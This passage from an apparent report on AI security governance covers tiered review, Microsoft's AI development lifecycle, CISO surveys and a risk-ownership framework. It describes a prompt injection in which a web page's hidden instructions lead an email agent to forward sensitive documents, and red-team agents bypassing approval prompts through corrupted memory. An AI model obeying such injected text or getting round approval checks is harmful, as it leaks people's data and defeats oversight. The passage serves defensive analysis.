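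Reviewers can easily make that mistake by judging a project by its purpose. *From code to care in hours*, an article about medical AI, recommends fast-tracking administrative tools, such as those that summarise meetings or sort emails, and evaluating diagnostic tools rigorously. That division makes sense for medical errors, but not for security. A tool that sorts emails reads text from strangers, and if it can also forward messages, an attacker could use it to steal confidential information. The article also notes that building a tool to predict sepsis is now as easy as building a meeting scheduler. Reviewers therefore cannot take a small budget or a short project as a sign of low risk.

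Teams also have a reason to understate the risk when they fill in the form. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* criticises a set of extra AI questions for the boards that review research on people, because researchers vouched for their own systems' transparency and fairness and reviewers had no criteria for judging the answers. It also objects that the questions did not adjust oversight as a system moved from old data to real decisions.

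Concrete questions about permissions would be harder to answer vaguely. A form could ask whether outsiders can get text to the model, what records it can read, and which actions it can take without a person's approval. The insurer's assistant would have started in a low tier while staff checked every reply, then moved up when the lead engineer removed that check. Under a similar rule in ONRAMP-AI-VRAR, a project moves to a higher tier if any factor in its risk score rises by a point or the overall score crosses 8.

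Microsoft uses a form of tiering. Tony Rice, a security manager in the office of its CISO, says the company applies automated controls throughout and concentrates human reviews on the most critical scenarios and assets. Microsoft also advises keeping a complete, categorised inventory of development assets, since a company cannot automate checks on systems it does not know about.

### Microsoft's lifecycle for AI

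Microsoft has required its teams to follow the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) since 2004. In February 2026, it announced an extension for AI that combines several of the arrangements above. Its reasons include prompt injection and the speed of development. AI risks also often begin in business processes and user interface design, which the SDL had traditionally left to other departments, and sensitive data can end up in caches and temporary memory, where ordinary access rules may not apply.

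Microsoft argues that security policy fails when teams mechanically tick off requirements. AI systems vary too much for one fixed list, so the company wants to give engineers examples of good practice, reusable designs and explanations of why a safeguard works. Security staff are supposed to help engineers write and test the requirements instead of policing them.

Six working principles, which Microsoft calls pillars, support this approach:

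- Research identifies new kinds of attack and safeguards against them.
- Policy sets the rules for development and deployment, and changes as the company learns.
- Standards turn those rules into consistent technical practices.
- Enablement gives teams the tools and training to follow them.
- Cross-functional collaboration brings in people from outside security.
- Continuous improvement feeds experience from real systems back into the rules.

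The extension also covers six technical areas.

| Area | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Threat modelling for AI | Find the threats specific to AI systems and choose safeguards |
| Observability | Record enough about a system's behaviour to detect problems |
| Memory protections | Protect sensitive data that the system stores and reuses |
| Agent identity and access control | Limit what each agent can do, especially when several work together |
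| Model publishing | Control how teams release and manage models |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Stop a system safely when something goes wrong |

Microsoft promised practical guidance on all six "in the coming months". It published detailed posts on threat modelling later in February and on observability in March, but does not appear to have published comparable posts on the other four by December 2026.

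The UK's Government Security Group recommends multiplying likelihood by impact, a common practice that Microsoft's post on threat modelling rejects. At Microsoft's scale, something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. Microsoft therefore uses impact to decide which risks come first, and likelihood to decide how to respond. Frequent failures need automated safeguards, while rare but severe ones may need a person to step in.

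The argument from scale is weaker for a smaller company. If the insurer's assistant handles 1,000 emails a day, a one-in-a-million accident would happen about once every three years. But the conclusion still holds for attacks, because an attacker can keep sending emails until one works.

Microsoft also tells teams to define actions that the system must never take, and to rethink a feature if they cannot defend it without unacceptable harm. These instructions are useful for a risk owner, but the post does not say who that is. It describes threat modelling as a responsibility shared across engineering, product and design, which could again leave the risk with no owner.

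The Microsoft post on observability gives an example of an attack that ordinary monitoring would miss. An email agent asks a research agent to look something up. The research agent fetches a web page with hidden instructions and passes them on as trusted information, and the email agent then forwards sensitive documents to outsiders. The system reports no errors because every component has worked normally. To trace the leak, the team would need a record of the text that each agent received, where it came from, which tools the agents used and what permissions they had.

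Microsoft wants observability to be a condition of release. If a team cannot reconstruct what an agent did, the system may not be ready. This test is more demanding than asking whether the team has finished a review, and a reviewer can apply it by staging an attack and asking the team to trace it. The logs create a new risk because they can contain customers' messages, so Microsoft advises restricting access to them and limiting what teams keep.

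Some of the recommended safeguards have known weaknesses. The threat modelling post suggests human approval for risky actions, but Microsoft's own Digital Defense Report says that in its red team testing, approval prompts were ignored, or bypassed by a policy stored in the agent's corrupted memory. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* acknowledges that the work adds development effort, slows systems down and creates more logs and approvals for staff to handle. It lists measures of success, such as finding misuse through monitoring before users report it, but gives no results.

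None of the posts gives figures on outcomes, so readers cannot tell whether the new lifecycle has made Microsoft's AI products safer. Microsoft is describing its own practice, and the observability post recommends several Microsoft products, some still in preview. At its Build conference in June 2026, Microsoft announced more tools and said that security teams struggle to keep up as developers move faster. That remark was about the industry and does not show that the lifecycle is failing.

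### What CISOs' confidence measures

In an IANS survey, CISOs with mature AI security programmes rated their current AI risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.8 for those with immature programmes. IANS's *AI Controls Reduce Risk. Organizational Readiness Builds Confidence* (2026) presents this difference as a reduction in risk, but the survey measured how much risk the CISOs thought they faced.

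Perceived risk is weak evidence of real security, particularly when one person rates both the programme and the risk. A CISO who has spent two years building a programme has a reason to think well of it, and an optimistic CISO may rate the programme as strong and the risk as low.

Testing can lead a CISO to rate the risk of an AI system higher. Suppose two insurers run identical assistants. One attacks its assistant 500 times and finds that five attacks work, so its CISO rates the risk at 7. The other has a policy but has tested nothing, and its CISO rates the risk at 3. The insurer with better information would look worse in a survey. This matters because few companies test. According to IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*, 66% of CISOs had a dedicated AI policy, but 71% had not tested their AI systems at all.

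A mature programme may still reduce risk, and a four-point gap is large. But the survey cannot distinguish safer systems from more comfortable CISOs without comparing the ratings with test results or incidents.

CISOs' confidence about the next 24 months went with clear ownership of AI governance, control of the budget, and leaders who understood the risk. Naidu (2026), in *80% of Optimistic CISOs Rate Leadership's AI Risk Understanding*, reports that 80% of optimists considered senior leaders' understanding fair or good, against 48% of pessimists. "Fair" is a low standard, so even the optimists may not have had well-informed leaders. Optimists were also more likely to say that their teams used AI effectively (70% against 38%).

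Nick Kakolowski, who directs research at IANS, was surprised that CISOs' feelings about current risk had little bearing on their confidence about the future. This is probably because CISOs judge today's risk by the safeguards they have, and future risk by whether the company will give them what they ask for. If so, the people closest to the problem see ownership, money and informed leaders as the lasting obstacles.

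### A "risk architecture" for AI-native teams

*Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, July 2026) tries to specify exactly what managers should put in place for teams whose products rely mainly on a model's output and can take several actions without approval. Iyer argues that managers usually assign an owner to each component, such as the database, while many AI failures arise between components or without any visible change. The framework gives each of these neglected areas an owner, a trigger that reveals trouble and the authority to contain it.

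| Area | Owner | Trigger | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | An owner for each tool or set of tools | The tool does something other than what its description promises | Disable the tool or fix its version |
| Sequences of actions | The agent's owner | A record of its actions shows one outside its remit | Stop the run |
| Links to other teams' systems | An owner named jointly by both teams | The output becomes more variable | Roll back both systems and correct the damage |
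| Model version | The model's owner | The quality of the output changes | Return to the old version after checking the effects |
| Unannounced changes | An owner for changes | A detector finds a new model, prompt or tool | Freeze the system |

The third row covers a problem that most responsibility matrices would miss. Suppose a faulty model update makes the insurer's assistant approve refunds it should refuse, and a separate payments system pays them. The assistant's team can restore the old model, but neither team is responsible for recovering the money. Iyer would assign that responsibility in advance.

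To evaluate the framework, Iyer built a computer model of three types of team: ordinary software teams, AI-native teams and a mixture of the two. For each possible failure, a team scored 0 to 2 points each for detecting it, containing it and passing it to the right person. A total of 2 or less out of 6 counted as low coverage. The median total was 4.5 for ordinary teams, 4 for mixed teams and 3 for AI-native teams. Only the AI-native teams had low coverage, for five of 15 failures. When they were given owners for tools, sequences of actions and links to other teams, none of the failures had low coverage.

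This result follows largely from the scoring method. The model assumes that AI-native teams lack those owners, and the score for passing a failure to the right person depends on having one. In Iyer's example, a model's output becomes more variable and breaks another team's software. Neither team can detect the cause, so the score is 0 for detection, 1 for containment and 0 for ownership. An unambiguous owner would add 2 points and raise the total to 3, which counts as medium coverage, even though the teams still could not detect the failure.

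The comparison between teams also depends on counting only the failures each type of team can have. When Iyer applied every failure to every team, ordinary software teams had the most low scores. Leaving out impossible failures is reasonable, but it means the AI-native teams faced a longer and harder list.

Iyer acknowledges these limits and tested the model by randomly changing its assumptions 2,000 times at each setting. The main findings usually held, except when the AI-native teams were given the three missing owners. This shows that the conclusion is consistent with its premise, but not that real teams lack these owners. Iyer's evidence for that comes from documented incidents and three senior engineering managers. In one incident, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. The airline denied responsibility, but the case doesn't show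 that no manager was in charge of the chatbot.

The three managers recognised the framework's categories and failures in 90 of 94 ratings. Two wanted a fix for failures between teams but did not expect to see one. Their answers suggest the framework describes familiar problems, but Iyer does not claim to have shown how real teams behave.

The model produced no new findings on security. Coverage of attacks such as prompt injection was medium for all three types of team. The framework is best used as a checklist for finding missing owners and powers, which takes little effort and does not depend on the scores.

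### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have measured the security of generative AI projects before and after an organisation adopted one of these arrangements, or compared similar projects under different ones. The nearest studies measured other outcomes. The Cloud Security Alliance linked mature governance to readiness for AI, according to its announcement, and the research boards' extra questions received a favourable report partly because reviewers found projects easier to assess.

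*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) notes a lack of quantitative evidence on whether internal monitoring is associated with better compliance, and examines 480 public AI incidents to help fill the gap. But a sample of incidents leaves out organisations whose monitoring prevented them. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) argues that companies have invested in policies and ethics boards but built almost nothing to enforce them. Its proposal for automatic enforcement is untested.

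Kim and colleagues describe a proper test of their method, in which researchers would randomly choose which projects use it, help the organisations act on the findings, and repeat the assessment over several years. The same design would suit the arrangements in this section. For example, researchers could give half of the departments in a group of companies an embedded specialist and the other half the same number of hours from a central team. Keeping the hours equal would separate the effect of the arrangement from that of having more staff. Swapping the groups after a year would also provide a before-and-after comparison.

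Outside testers who did not know which department had which arrangement would attack every system in the same way. They would record how many systems had a serious weakness and how long the teams took to fix it. The researchers would also record how long projects waited for approval and search for projects that had avoided it, because an arrangement could make the reviewed systems safer while leading more projects to avoid review.

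A study that counted security incidents would need far more projects than one that counted weaknesses found by testers, because incidents are much rarer. If 2% of projects had an incident each year, researchers would need about 2,300 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1%. If testers found a serious weakness in 60% of systems, about 95 projects in each group would be enough to detect a fall to 40%.

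Projects in the same department share managers and habits, so each adds less information than an independent project would. With five projects per department and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the required sample rises by 40%, to about 132 projects, or 27 departments, in each group. Few companies have 54 departments building generative AI systems, so several companies would have to take part and let outsiders see their weaknesses.
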